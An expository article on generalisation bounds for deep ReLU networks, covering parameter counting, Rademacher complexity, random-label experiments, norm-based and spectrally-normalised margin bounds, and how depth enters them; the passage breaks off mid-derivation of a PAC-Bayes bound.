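# Generalisation bounds for deep ReLU networks: norms, smoothness and the dependence on architecture

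## What does a generalisation bound promise, and why is counting parameters not enough?

A generalisation bound is a theorem that gives an upper limit on how much worse a trained model can do on new data than on its training data. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis developed the first such bounds from the 1960s onwards, and for simple models such as linear classifiers they are often informative. For deep neural networks they usually are not, because the textbook bounds on error are far above 100% even for networks that classify most new images correctly. Researchers have therefore tried to replace the number of parameters in these bounds with other measures of complexity, such as the size of the weights or the smoothness of the function the network computes.

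Practitioners add layers because deeper networks often perform better, yet most of the bounds get worse with every extra layer. In *Deep learning*, a survey of the theory, Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021) remark that none of the results they review supports the idea that depth improves generalisation.

### Networks, losses and the gap

A feedforward ReLU network multiplies its input vector x by a matrix of weights, replaces every negative entry of the result with zero, multiplies by the next matrix, and so on to the output:

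f(x) = W_L φ(W_{L−1} φ(… φ(W₁x))), with φ(z) = max(0, z).

The function φ is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. The depth L is the number of weight matrices, and the width w is the number of units in a layer. In classification, the last matrix produces one score per class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score.

The theory assumes that the n training examples, each an input x with its label y, are independent draws from one unknown distribution. A loss function puts a number on each prediction; the simplest, the zero-one loss, is 1 for a wrong class and 0 for the right one. The training loss is the average over the n examples. The expected loss is the average over the whole distribution, which nobody can compute but which a test set estimates. Expected loss minus training loss is the generalisation gap, and a typical bound on it has this form: with probability at least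 1 − δ over the draw of the training set,

expected loss ≤ training loss + (complexity) / √n.

The small number δ allows for the chance that the sample is unrepresentative. If the right-hand side is an error rate of 100% or more, the bound is vacuous, since every classifier satisfies it.

An error bound below 100% meets only a minimal standard. Valle-Pérez and Louis (2020), in *Generalization bounds for deep learning*, list seven requirements for a good bound. For example, it should shrink with more data at the same rate as the true error, and it should reproduce the differences in error between architectures. A bound can be correct and non-vacuous and still be larger for a deep network than for a shallow one with higher test error.

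Many bounds for networks use a stricter count of training errors, based on margins. The margin of an example is the score of its correct class minus the highest score of any other class. If a network gives a picture of a cat 2.3 for "cat" and 1.9 for "dog", the highest-scoring other class, the margin is 0.4. The margin loss at level γ is the fraction of examples with margin γ or less, so this picture counts as correct at γ = 0 and as an error at γ = 0.5. The stricter count is useful because a small change in the scores cannot overturn a decision with a large margin.

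### Uniform convergence and Rademacher complexity

If a network's weights were fixed before anyone collected the data, its training loss would be close to its expected loss by the law of large numbers. But training selects weights that suit these particular n examples, so the training loss is biased downwards. The standard remedy is uniform convergence, which means proving that training and expected loss are close for every function in a class at once, including whichever one training selects. However, the worst function in the class determines the bound, and in some settings uniform convergence provably fails for classifiers that generalise well.

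How large the worst gap can be depends on how well the class can fit noise, which is what Rademacher complexity measures. Give each input xᵢ in the sample a random sign σᵢ, +1 or −1 by the flip of a coin. Find the function in the class F whose outputs agree best with the signs, and average over all the flips:

Rad(F) = average over signs of [ max over f in F of (1/n) Σᵢ σᵢ f(xᵢ) ].

For example, let the inputs be x = 1 and x = 2, and let the class consist of threshold rules, which output +1 above some threshold and −1 below it. On these inputs the rules can produce three patterns: (+1, +1), (−1, +1) and (−1, −1). Of the four equally likely draws of signs, three match one of these patterns exactly, for a score of 1. For the fourth, (+1, −1), the best available score is 0. The complexity is the average of these scores, 3/4. A class with a single function would have complexity 0, and a class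 that produces all four patterns would have complexity 1, meaning it can fit any noise on this sample.

Sutherland (2024), in *Statistical Learning Theory*, a set of course notes, proves the theorem that turns this number into a bound. For losses between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ, every function in the class satisfies

expected loss − training loss ≤ 2 Rad + √(log(1/δ) / 2n),

where Rad is the complexity of the class of losses, averaged over samples. The proof replaces the expected loss with the average loss on an imaginary second sample. Both samples come from the same distribution, so swapping the i-th examples between them changes nothing on average, and the random signs enter as a record of the swaps. Separating the two samples again produces the factor of 2. The last term is minor: with 50,000 examples and δ = 0.01 it is about 0.007. Nearly everything therefore depends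 on Rad, and there is little slack to recover, because the expected worst gap in the class is also at least half the Rademacher complexity, less a term of order 1/√n.

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest ratio of change in output to change in input. We need one more lemma to get from losses to networks, which is that passing the outputs of a class through a function with Lipschitz constant M multiplies the complexity by at most M. For two classes and a single score, we replace the zero-one loss with a ramp that falls from 1 at margin 0 to 0 at margin γ. The ramp has Lipschitz constant 1/γ, so the error on new data is at most the margin loss on the training data plus (2/γ) Rad(F), plus the small term. We still have to bound Rad(F) for a class of networks.

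### Counting parameters

The classical answer uses the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. A class shatters a set of inputs if it can produce every labelling of them, and its VC-dimension is the size of the largest set it shatters. The threshold rules have VC-dimension 1 because they can label one point either way but cannot produce (+1, −1) on two points. For a class of VC-dimension d, the Rademacher complexity is at most of order √(d/n), up to a logarithmic factor, and some distributions attain that rate. A useful guarantee therefore needs more than d examples.

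For ReLU networks, the largest possible d is known up to constant and logarithmic factors. *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues, 2017) proves that the largest VC-dimension of a network with p parameters and depth L lies between c·pL·log(p/L) and C·pL·log p, for constants c and C. Ignoring those factors, this is the number of parameters times the depth. The construction behind the lower bound stores the desired labels in the binary digits of the weights. The first layer selects the weight for the given input, and the later layers extract its digits in blocks. A deeper network can extract more digits from the same weight, which explains the factor L. If step functions replace the ReLUs, the VC-dimension no longer depends on depth.

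Gradient descent seems unlikely to produce such a network. The VC-dimension is also sensitive to tiny changes in the activation function. Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin give an example in which adding an arbitrarily small sine wave to the ReLU raises the VC-dimension of a one-parameter class from a small constant to infinity.

In a fully connected network p is about Lw², so the VC-dimension is about L²w². Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro (2017), in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks*, give the resulting bound on the gap as order √(L²w²/n). For real networks, this is far too large to be useful. The lecture slides *Is ERM enough?* (2023), from the University of British Columbia, put the VC-dimension of ResNet-50, an image classifier with about 25 million parameters and depth 50, above 1 billion. The ImageNet training set has 1.28 million images,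 so the bound, ignoring constants, is an error rate of roughly 2,800%. Widening the layers also always raises the parameter count, and with it the bound, even though it often lowers the test error.

### Fitting random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* that a sharper analysis of the same class of networks would not repair this. They replaced every label in CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes, with a random one. Then they trained standard networks on it with the settings they had used for the true labels. The accuracies below, in per cent, are for networks trained without weight decay (a penalty on large weights) or data augmentation. All five networks reached 100% training accuracy on the true labels.

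| Network | Parameters | Test, true labels | Training, random labels | Test, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1,649,402 | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| Same, without batch normalisation | 1,649,402 | 82.00 | 100.0 | 10.12 |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 1,387,786 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Fully connected, 3 hidden layers of 512 | 1,735,178 | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |
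| Fully connected, 1 hidden layer of 512 | 1,209,866 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |

On ImageNet, with a thousand classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.20% of the random labels. The networks also fitted CIFAR-10 when pure noise replaced the images. In principle, such fits do not require a large network. Zhang and colleagues prove that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d weights, where d is the input dimension, can fit any labels on n distinct examples. For their cropped CIFAR-10 images, that is about 102,000 weights, less than a tenth of the number in the smallest network in the table.

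The same network, small Inception, had a generalisation gap of about 14 percentage points on the true labels and about 90 on random ones. A bound that depends only on the architecture, the training procedure and n has the same value in both runs, and since it must hold for the random labels, that value cannot be much below 90 points. This rules out the VC-dimension, and the Rademacher complexity of all the functions the architecture can represent, as explanations of the 14-point gap. It also rules out uniform stability, a worst-case measure of how much the loss can change when one training example changes, because it is a property of the algorithm and does not depend on the labels.

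Explicit regularisation is only a slightly better explanation. Small Inception reached 89.05% test accuracy with weight decay and augmentation and 85.75% with neither, so these techniques help but are not the reason the network generalises. Removing regularisation had a larger effect on ImageNet, where test accuracy fell from 77.84% to 59.80%, though the network with dropout and weight decay could still fit 91.18% of random labels. AlexNet with weight decay was an exception, as it failed to fit random labels on CIFAR-10. *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization* (2021), a republication of the work, keeps the same conclusion.

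The experiment does not rule out explanations based on quantities measured on the trained network, since these can differ between the two runs. Even without weight decay to penalise large weights, gradient descent may end at small ones when the labels are easy to fit. The fact that networks generalise without regularisation therefore does not rule out explanations based on weight norms, although *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that it does. Nagarajan's thesis, *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021), starts from the idea that if the norms stay small on clean labels and grow on noisy ones, a bound that contains them can distinguish the two cases.

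### Norms in place of counts

For linear predictors such a bound exists, and its proof takes a few lines. Let f(x) = v·x, with the norm of v at most B and the norm of every input at most C. The vector v that best matches a draw of signs points along the sum Σσᵢxᵢ, so the Rademacher complexity is B/n times the average length of that sum. In the squared length the cross terms σᵢσⱼ(xᵢ·xⱼ) average to zero, which leaves Σ‖xᵢ‖², at most nC². Hence

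Rad ≤ BC / √n.

The number of parameters does not appear in this bound. With B = 10, C = 1, margin 1 and 50,000 examples, the complexity term 2BC/√n is about 0.09, whether v has a hundred entries or a billion. Support vector machines, which look for a large margin with a small norm, rely on this guarantee, and norm-based theory tries to extend it to deep networks.

Zhang and colleagues found that a smaller norm does not reliably indicate a better predictor. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, wavelet preprocessing cut the test error of an exactly fitted kernel method from 1.2% to 0.6%, while the norm of the solution rose from about 220 to 390. These norms alone do not refute the bound, because it multiplies the norm by the size of the inputs, which preprocessing also changes.

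A network has matrices in place of the vector v, and several norms measure the size of a matrix. A matrix's singular values are its stretching factors along its principal directions. The spectral norm is the largest singular value, which is the most the matrix can stretch any vector. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared singular values, or equivalently of the squared entries. Because a ReLU never increases the distance between two vectors, the product of the layers' spectral norms is an upper limit on the Lipschitz constant of the whole network.

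Any sensible measure must also stay the same under a symmetry of ReLU networks. Scaling the input of a ReLU by a positive number scales its output by the same number, a property called positive homogeneity. Doubling W₁ and halving W₂ therefore leaves the function unchanged, because ½W₂φ(2W₁x) = ½W₂ · 2φ(W₁x) = W₂φ(W₁x). If both matrices had Frobenius norm 1, the sum of their squared norms rises from 2 to 4.25, while the product of the norms is still 1. With larger scaling factors, the sum can grow without limit while the test error stays fixed, which is one reason why products of norms are so common in this literature. Doubling the last matrix alone doubles every margin but changes no prediction, so a margin is meaningful only relative to the norms.

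We can compare the bounds on a single example network. It has width 1,024, and each weight matrix has rank 10 with all its non-zero singular values equal to 1. Inputs have norm 1 and the margin is 1. Every layer therefore has spectral norm 1 and Frobenius norm √10, about 3.16, and the network's Lipschitz constant is at most 1 at any depth.

Ignoring constants and logarithms, parameter counting requires L²w² training examples for this network, or about 26 million at depth 5 and 105 million at depth 10. Doubling the depth quadruples the requirement because it doubles both the number of parameters and the factor L that multiplies it. The low rank of the weight matrices doesn't reduce the requirement, although about 20,000 numbers are enough to specify each matrix of a million entries. The requirement would also be the same if every weight were a thousand times larger.

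## How do weight norms yield a bound, and where does depth enter?

For linear predictors, the Rademacher complexity is at most BC/√n, where B limits the norm of the weight vector and C the norm of the inputs. The analogous bound for a network with L layers limits the Frobenius norm of each weight matrix W_j to B_j and uses the product P = B₁B₂⋯B_L. *Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks* (Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro, 2015) proved such a bound. It does not depend explicitly on the network's width, but it includes a factor of about 2^L. Later work removed most of that factor, but P remains, and in most networks it also grows exponentially with depth.

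### Peeling off one layer at a time

The proof removes the layers one by one until only the inputs are left. Take networks with a single output, so that W_L is a single row, and let g(x) be the vector that the earlier layers pass to the last ReLU. For a given draw of signs, the score of a network is Σσᵢ W_L φ(g(xᵢ)). As in the linear case, the best row points along the vector Σσᵢφ(g(xᵢ)), so

Σσᵢ W_L φ(g(xᵢ)) ≤ B_L ‖Σσᵢφ(g(xᵢ))‖.

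This step replaces W_L by the factor B_L. The next matrix sits behind a ReLU. Write g(x) = W_{L−1}h(x), and let w_k be the row of weights into unit k, with direction u_k = w_k/‖w_k‖. Positive homogeneity lets the length of each row move outside the ReLU:

‖Σσᵢφ(W_{L−1}h(xᵢ))‖² = Σ_k ‖w_k‖² (Σᵢσᵢφ(u_k·h(xᵢ)))².

The squared lengths ‖w_k‖² add up to at most B²_{L−1}, so the right-hand side is largest when the unit with the best direction has all the weight. This maximum is the same whether the layer has one unit or a million, which is why the width drops out.

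What remains is B_{L−1} times the largest value of |Σσᵢφ(u·h(xᵢ))| over directions u and functions h. Without the absolute value, the contraction lemma would remove the ReLU at no cost, because its Lipschitz constant is 1. The absolute value means that the sum may be large and positive or large and negative. Both cases are equally likely, since the random signs are symmetric, and adding them together gives a factor of 2. With the ReLU gone, the largest |u·Σσᵢh(xᵢ)| over directions u is simply ‖Σσᵢh(xᵢ)‖. The result of the step is

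avg max ‖Σσᵢφ(W_{L−1}h(xᵢ))‖ ≤ 2B_{L−1} · avg max ‖Σσᵢh(xᵢ)‖,

where the average is over the signs and the maximum over the networks in the class. The right-hand side has the same form as the left with one matrix and one ReLU fewer, so the step can start again. After L−1 rounds only the inputs remain, and the average length of Σσᵢxᵢ is at most C√n. Hence

Rad ≤ 2^(L−1) · PC/√n.

Later papers usually round the factor up to 2^L.

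The 2 appears because the ReLU treats positive and negative inputs differently. If an activation satisfies φ(−z) = −φ(z), reversing the sign of u reverses the sign of the sum, so the absolute value makes no difference. For such activations, Neyshabur and colleagues proved a bound without the exponential factor, using the sum of absolute weights into each unit as the norm. They also showed that for the ReLU, an induction of this kind must allow for some increase at each layer. Suppose two functions have outputs (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) on three inputs. The next layer can take half their difference, (½, −½, 0), which the ReLU turns into (½, 0, 0). When the signs are (−1, −1, +1), the two original functions both score 0, and the new one scores ½ in absolute value. Over all eight draws of signs, the average of the best absolute score rises from 1.5 to 1.625. They left open whether some other proof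 could avoid an explicit dependence on depth.

The choice of norm also determines whether the width must be limited. Suppose we limit the Euclidean norm of the weights into each unit separately, instead of the norm of the whole matrix. We could then replace a unit with w copies and average them in the next layer with weights of 1/w. The function stays the same, but the weights into the averaging unit have norm 1/√w, where a single connection had norm 1. At width 1,024, each extra averaging layer therefore divides the product of per-unit norms by 32. Neyshabur and colleagues conclude that, beyond two layers, such per-unit limits guarantee nothing unless the width is limited too. The Frobenius norm avoids this problem because copying the unit multiplies the norm of its own layer by √w, which offsets the reduction in the next layer.

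### From 2^L to the square root of L

Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir (2017), in *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks*, kept the peeling argument but applied it to a different quantity. Let S = Σσᵢf(xᵢ) be the score of a network f. For any λ > 0, Jensen's inequality gives

avg max S ≤ (1/λ) log( avg max exp(λS) ).

The exponential function is positive, increasing and convex, and this is enough for the peeling step to work inside it. Each ReLU still costs a factor of 2. But the factors now multiply up inside the logarithm, where 2^L becomes L log 2:

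n · Rad ≤ (L log 2)/λ + (1/λ) log( avg exp(λZ) ), with Z = P‖Σσᵢxᵢ‖.

The second term involves only the inputs. The average of Z is at most PC√n, and reversing one sign changes Z by at most 2PC, so Z rarely strays far from its average. A standard concentration inequality limits the second term to PC√n + λP²C²n/2. A larger λ reduces the first term and increases the last one, and the best compromise gives

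Rad ≤ (√(2 log 2 · L) + 1) · PC/√n.

At depth 10, the factor in front is 4.7, compared with 512 in the older bound. At depth 50, it is 9.3, compared with 5.6 × 10¹⁴.

One explanation for the large improvement is that each layer doubles the number of cases, by adding a choice between a positive and a negative sum, whereas the older proof in effect doubles the best score. The largest of 2^L random quantities with bell-shaped distributions exceeds a typical one by a factor of only about √L. Golowich and colleagues consider replacing the exponential with a faster-growing function to weaken the dependence on L further, but point out that the proof would then need the average of that function of ‖Σσᵢxᵢ‖, which is hard to control.

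The method also works for other norms. If the absolute values of the weights into each unit of layer j sum to at most B_j, the factor becomes 2√(L + 1 + log d), where d is the input dimension. The theorem covers a single output, but the argument extends to several outputs followed by a Lipschitz loss, as needed for classification.

The theorem fixes the limits B_j in advance, but ordinary training does not limit the norms, so the bound cannot be applied directly to a trained network. The usual remedy is to apply the theorem to a series of limits, each twice the last, and to divide the failure probability δ among them. The bound then holds with the norms measured after training, though it is looser by a constant and a logarithmic term.

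### Networks that gain nothing from extra layers

Golowich and colleagues argue that even √L must be too much in some cases. Take a network in which every layer has a single unit, so that W₁ is a vector and all later weights are numbers. By positive homogeneity,

φ(w₃ φ(w₂ φ(W₁x))) = φ(w₂w₃W₁x)

when w₂ and w₃ are positive, and if either is negative the output is zero. A thousand such layers compute exactly the functions that one ReLU can compute with a weight vector of norm P. The complexity of the class is at most PC/√n at every depth, and a good bound should reflect that.

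The depth-independent bound relies on the fact that a very deep network with a small product of norms must have a layer close to rank 1, unless it shrinks its input to almost nothing. Diagonal matrices without activations show why. Suppose each layer is a 2×2 diagonal matrix with Frobenius norm 1. If both diagonal entries are 1/√2, ten layers shrink both coordinates of the input by a factor of 32. Many layers can preserve a coordinate only if nearly all the weight lies on the same entry in every layer, which makes each matrix close to rank 1.

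For a general matrix, the ratio of the Frobenius norm to the spectral norm is at least 1, and it equals 1 only if the matrix has rank 1. Let S now stand for the product of the spectral norms. Then P/S is the product of the L layers' ratios, so at least one of the first r layers has a ratio of at most (P/S)^(1/r). If P/S is 100, for example, at least one of the first 50 layers has a matrix whose second singular value is at most 45% of its first. For the first 500 layers, the bound falls to 14%.

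Replacing that matrix by its best rank-1 approximation changes the network's output only a little. The layers up to the replaced matrix now deliver a single number, and everything after it is a function of that number. So the deep network is close to a network of depth at most r, followed by a one-dimensional function with a limited Lipschitz constant. Golowich and colleagues prove that adding an arbitrary function of this kind raises the complexity by little more than logarithmic factors. The complexity of the shallow part grows like √(r/n), the error of the approximation shrinks like 1/√r, and r can be chosen freely. At r ≈ √n both are of order n^(−1/4). For margin 1, and up to constants and logarithms of n, the result is

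Rad ≤ PC · min{ √log(P/S) / n^(1/4), √(L/n) },

where the logarithm counts as 1 if it is smaller.

The first term does not contain L, but it falls slowly with more data. Halving it takes 16 times as many examples, while halving the second term takes four times as many. With 50,000 examples, the first term is smaller than the second only beyond about 220 layers, even when the logarithm is 1. In addition, the bound is independent of depth only if P and P/S stay bounded as layers are added. Golowich and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is restrictive in practice, since a Frobenius norm of 2 in every layer makes P equal to 2^L.

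### Sellke's refinement

Sellke (2023), in *On Size-Independent Sample Complexity of ReLU Networks*, found a way to remove √L in most cases without accepting the slower rate. His theorem uses a limit s_j on the spectral norm of each matrix as well as the limit B_j on its Frobenius norm. Let R(d) be the product of the ratios s_j/B_j over the first d layers, with R(0) = 1. Then

Rad ≤ 15 · (PC/√n) · √( R(0) + R(1) + … + R(L−1) ).

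Each R(d) is at most 1, so the sum is at most L and, apart from the constant, the bound is never worse than the one with √L. If every ratio is at most ½, for example, the terms fall geometrically and the sum stays below 2 at any depth. The bound depends explicitly on depth only when the ratio is close to 1 in nearly all of the initial layers, which means that those matrices are close to rank 1.

The proof applies Golowich and colleagues' argument to successive blocks of layers instead of to the whole network at once. At the end of each block, the output is at most C times the product of the spectral norms of all layers so far. Reversing one sign therefore changes the best score by less than the Frobenius norms alone imply, so the score stays closer to its average. A block of k layers that begins after layer d contributes R(d)√k to the bound instead of √k. Sellke starts a new block each time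 R has halved, so later blocks contribute less and less.

The matrices in the thin network all have rank 1, so every R(d) equals 1 and Sellke's bound keeps its √L. Extra layers add no capacity in that network, so the remaining √L must be slack in the proof, which the bound with the slower rate removes. The newer theory in *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026) also has an explicit depth factor. It limits a norm of the function as a whole, and the factor is, in almost all cases, at most √L or at most L, depending on a scale parameter and ignoring logarithms.

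For the example network, each ratio s_j/B_j is 1/√10, so the sum is about 1.46 at any depth. Sellke's factor, which includes a constant of 15, is therefore about 18. The factor of Golowich and colleagues reaches 18 only at depth 212, so the older formula gives a smaller number for networks of ordinary depth.

### Explicit and hidden dependence on depth

Depth enters these bounds explicitly through the factors 2^L and √L, and implicitly through the product P, which has one factor for each layer. *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks* (Ledent, Alves and Lei, 2025) gives an example of how large the implicit dependence can be. If every matrix has spectral norm 1 and rank r, with equal non-zero singular values, then each squared Frobenius norm is r, and the number of examples required grows like r^L.

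The example network is this case with r = 10. The number of examples required is proportional to the square of the complexity, so each layer multiplies P² by 10, and the explicit factor 2^L becomes 4^L. *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* (2017) writes the 2015 bound in this squared form, as a product of terms 4‖W_j‖²_F divided by the squared margin. The table ignores constants and logarithms.

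| Bound | Examples required | Depth 5 | Depth 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter counting | L²w² | 2.6 × 10⁷ | 1.0 × 10⁸ |
| Neyshabur and colleagues | 4^L · 10^L | 1.0 × 10⁸ | 1.0 × 10¹⁶ |
| Golowich and colleagues | L · 10^L | 5 × 10⁵ | 1 × 10¹¹ |
| Sellke | 1.46 · 10^L | 1.5 × 10⁵ | 1.5 × 10¹⁰ |

From depth 5 to depth 10, the explicit factor in the bound of Golowich and colleagues doubles, while the hidden factor grows 100,000-fold. Their bound improves on parameter counting up to depth 6 and is worse from depth 7. Sellke removes the explicit factor, which saves a factor of about 7 at depth 10.

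The required number of examples grows mildly in this example because the matrices have low rank. If every entry of a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix has magnitude of about 1/32, its Frobenius norm is about 32, and each such layer multiplies the required number of examples by about 1,024 instead of 10.

Rescaling the weights does not lower the error bound, because the bound contains P divided by the margin. Dividing every matrix of the example network by √10 makes P equal to 1 at any depth, but at depth 10 it also cuts the margin from 1 to 0.00001.

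The sum of the squared norms, which weight decay penalises, does not reveal the hidden dependence either. In the example network this sum only doubles, from 50 to 100, when the depth goes from 5 to 10, while P² grows from 10⁵ to 10¹⁰. For a given product, the sum is smallest when all layers have equal norms, and a ReLU network can always be rescaled to make them equal without changing its function. A limit of T on the sum therefore allows P² to be as large as (T/L)^L. Neyshabur and colleagues prove that if only this sum is limited, the number of examples required must grow exponentially with depth.

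### Can the product be avoided?

The thin network also shows that any bound based only on Frobenius norms must include their product. Take n mutually orthogonal inputs of norm C. For each draw of signs, let the weight vector of a single ReLU have norm P and point towards the sum of the inputs whose sign is +1. The ReLU outputs about PC/√(n/2) on each of those inputs, which make up about half of the total, and zero on the rest. The Rademacher complexity is therefore about PC/√(2n). A thin network of any depth can compute these functions, so this is a lower bound at every depth. The upper bound of Golowich and colleagues is larger only by a factor of √L, up to a constant.

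*Approximation bounds for norm constrained deep neural networks* (2025) similarly derives a lower bound for ReLU networks from the fact that the class contains linear functions. Golowich and colleagues prove a more general result for a family of matrix norms that includes the spectral and Frobenius norms. It implies that limits on the spectral norms alone leave a factor of √w in the complexity. However, their construction for more than one layer needs an activation that is not entrywise, so it does not strictly apply to deep ReLU networks. *The Sample Complexity of One-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* (2022) closes part of this gap by proving that spectral norms are not enough for networks with one hidden layer and an entrywise activation.

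What such lower bounds mean for classification is less clear. Nong and Ledent (2026), in *Generalization Bounds for Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity*, object that several of them reflect the scale of the output more than the complexity of the class. They point to a lower bound whose proof uses a ReLU network of width 1 with a one-dimensional input. Such a network computes aφ(x) or aφ(−x), with a between −P and P. Its Rademacher complexity is proportional to P because its outputs are. With P = 100,000 and n = 50,000 examples, P/√n is about 450. But the sign of the output can follow only a handful of patterns, which are the same for every positive P. A loss capped at 1, such as the ramp loss, also removes most of the effect of very large outputs.

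The objection is convincing for one-dimensional inputs but less so for orthogonal ones. If the orthogonal inputs have norm 1, a thin network with norm product P can output 1 on any P² of them and 0 on the rest. A larger product therefore lets the network fit arbitrary labels on more inputs, and a bounded loss would not remove this effect.

Nong and Ledent also point out that the lower bounds do not cover networks whose spectral norms are of order 1, which matters more for the example network. In the functions that attain the lower bound, each weight matrix has all its norm in a single direction, so the Lipschitz constant is P, which would be 100,000 with the Frobenius norms of the example network at depth 10. The example network has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. The lower bound therefore shows that 10¹⁰ examples are necessary if only the Frobenius norms are known, but not how many are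 necessary if the spectral norms are known too.

Knowing only the Lipschitz constant is not enough in practice. Golowich and colleagues note that the complexity of the class of all functions with a given Lipschitz constant does not depend on network depth, but the resulting bound falls only like n^(−1/d), where n is the number of examples and d is the input dimension. For inputs with 1,024 coordinates, halving the bound would take 2^1024 times as many examples.

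## What do spectral norms, margins and distance from initialisation change?

In the example network, the product of the Frobenius norms grows by a factor of √10 with every layer, although the network's Lipschitz constant never exceeds 1. Two bounds from 2017 use the product of the spectral norms instead, which is 1 for this network at any depth. The sizes of the layers still matter, but their contributions add up instead of multiplying. *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks* (Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky) derives one bound by counting how many networks it takes to approximate all the others. *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks* (Neyshabur and colleagues) derives the other by adding noise to the trained weights.

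### The bound term by term

Let s_j be the spectral norm of W_j, and S the product s₁s₂⋯s_L. The bound of Bartlett and colleagues compares W_j with a reference matrix M_j, which can be anything, including zero, as long as it does not depend on the data. Let a_j be the sum of the lengths of the rows of W_j − M_j, with one row for each unit. For inputs of norm at most C and any margin γ, the error on new data exceeds the margin loss on the training data by at most

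(CS / γ√n) · ( (a₁/s₁)^(2/3) + … + (a_L/s_L)^(2/3) )^(3/2),

ignoring constants, logarithms and a small term for δ. The guarantee covers all networks and all margins at once, so we can insert the norms measured after training. It has no explicit dependence on the number of classes.

The first factor measures the size of the inputs relative to their distance from a change of decision. If an input moves by a distance t, the difference between two scores changes by at most 2St. An example with margin γ is therefore at least γ/(2S) away from any input that the network classifies differently. Bartlett and colleagues found that examples with small margins are easier to disturb. When they added the same level of noise to CIFAR-10 images, the prediction changed in 5.86% of cases for the 100 images with the smallest margins and in 0.04% of cases for images with large margins.

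The second factor measures the size of the layers. If the reference matrix M_j is zero, the ratio a_j/s_j ranges from 1, for a matrix with a single non-zero row, to w, for the identity matrix. It is odd that the identity has the largest ratio, since it passes its input on unchanged, but a different reference matrix can correct this. Bartlett and colleagues use zero for AlexNet but suggest the identity for residual networks, where each layer adds a change to its input, so that a_j measures only the change.

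Some dependence on S is unavoidable. Bartlett and colleagues prove, by comparison with linear functions, that the Rademacher complexity can be as large as a constant times S when the only constraint is a bound on S. Their lower bound does not contain the second factor, so it does not show how much of that factor is necessary.

### Covering one layer at a time

The proof uses covering numbers. A set of functions covers a class at distance ε if every function in the class lies within ε of one in the set, and the covering number is the size of the smallest such set. Distance is measured between the functions' outputs on the training inputs. The bound depends on the logarithm of the covering number, because the best match with random signs among N candidates grows only like √(log N).

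Take a single layer with reference zero, and let b be the square root of the sum of the squared lengths of its n input vectors. We can write the layer's output as a weighted average of very simple outputs, each from a matrix with only one non-zero entry. If we draw k of these at random according to their weights, their plain average typically lies within a_j·b/√k of the true output. An accuracy of ε_j therefore takes k = (a_j·b/ε_j)² draws. Each draw has at most 2w² possible results, one for each position and sign of the non-zero entry, so at most (2w²)^k averages cover the layer. The logarithm of this number is

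(a_j·b/ε_j)² · log(2w²),

where the width appears explicitly only inside a logarithm.

In a deep network, an error of ε_j in layer j passes through the layers above. ReLUs never increase it, and the matrices multiply it by at most s_{j+1}⋯s_L. Call the resulting error in the output e_j. The layers below affect the size of the input to layer j, which is at most C√n·s₁⋯s_{j−1}. Inserting both turns the logarithm for layer j into

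nC² · S² · (a_j/s_j)² / e_j²,

apart from the factor log(2w²). The product S is nearly complete here because every other layer enlarges either the input of layer j or its error.

We cover the whole network by combining the covers of its layers, so the logarithms of their sizes add up, and so do the errors e_j. For a given total error, the combined cover is smallest when each layer's share of the error is proportional to (a_j/s_j)^(2/3). The sum of the logarithms then contains the cube of the sum of these terms. Bounding the Rademacher complexity involves the square root of this logarithm, which leaves that sum with the exponent 3/2.

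The omitted factors are large. When the limits on the norms are fixed in advance, the complexity term contains the factor 72·log(2w)·log n, which is about 5,900 for a width w of 1,024 and n = 50,000 examples.

### Adding noise to the weights

A PAC-Bayes bound applies to a randomised predictor, whose weights come from a probability distribution Q. This distribution may depend on the training data, but the bound compares it with a distribution P fixed beforehand. The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. With probability at least 1 − δ,

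expected loss ≤ training loss + 2√( 2(KL + log(2n/δ)) / (n−1) ),

where both losses are averages over Q.

Neyshabur and colleagues take P to be independent Gaussian noise around zero, with standard deviation σ in every weight. Q is the same noise around the trained weights. The divergence is then the sum of the weight matrices' squared Frobenius norms, divided by 2σ². More noise reduces the divergence, but too much would spoil the network's predictions.

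The proof obtains a guarantee for the trained network itself by requiring that, with probability at least ½, the noise changes every score by less than γ/4 on every possible input. The difference between any two scores then changes by less than γ/2. Half of the margin covers this change when the proof moves from the trained network to the noisy one on new data, and the other half covers it when the proof moves back on the training data.

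A perturbation lemma determines how much noise this condition allows. If the noise matrix U_j in each layer has a spectral norm of at most s_j/L, the output moves by at most

e · CS · ( ‖U₁‖/s₁ + … + ‖U_L‖/s_L ),

where e is 2.718… and ‖U_j‖ is the spectral norm. The proof follows the difference between the two networks upwards. Each layer multiplies the existing difference by at most s_j + ‖U_j‖, which is at most (1 + 1/L)·s_j. It also adds new error, at most ‖U_j‖ times the size of the layer's input. Over L layers the factors 1 + 1/L multiply to less than e.

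For the example network, where C, S and the margin are all 1, the output may change by up to 0.25. The lemma therefore permits noise in every layer with a spectral norm of up to 1.8% of that layer's own at depth 5, and up to 0.9% at depth 10.

A matrix of Gaussian noise has a spectral norm of order σ√w. By positive homogeneity, we can first rescale all layers to have the same spectral norm s, and the lemma then allows a σ of order γs/(CS·L√w). Inserting this into the divergence gives a bound on the gap of

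(CS / γ√n) · L√w · √( ‖W₁‖²_F/s₁² + … + ‖W_L‖²_F/s_L² ),

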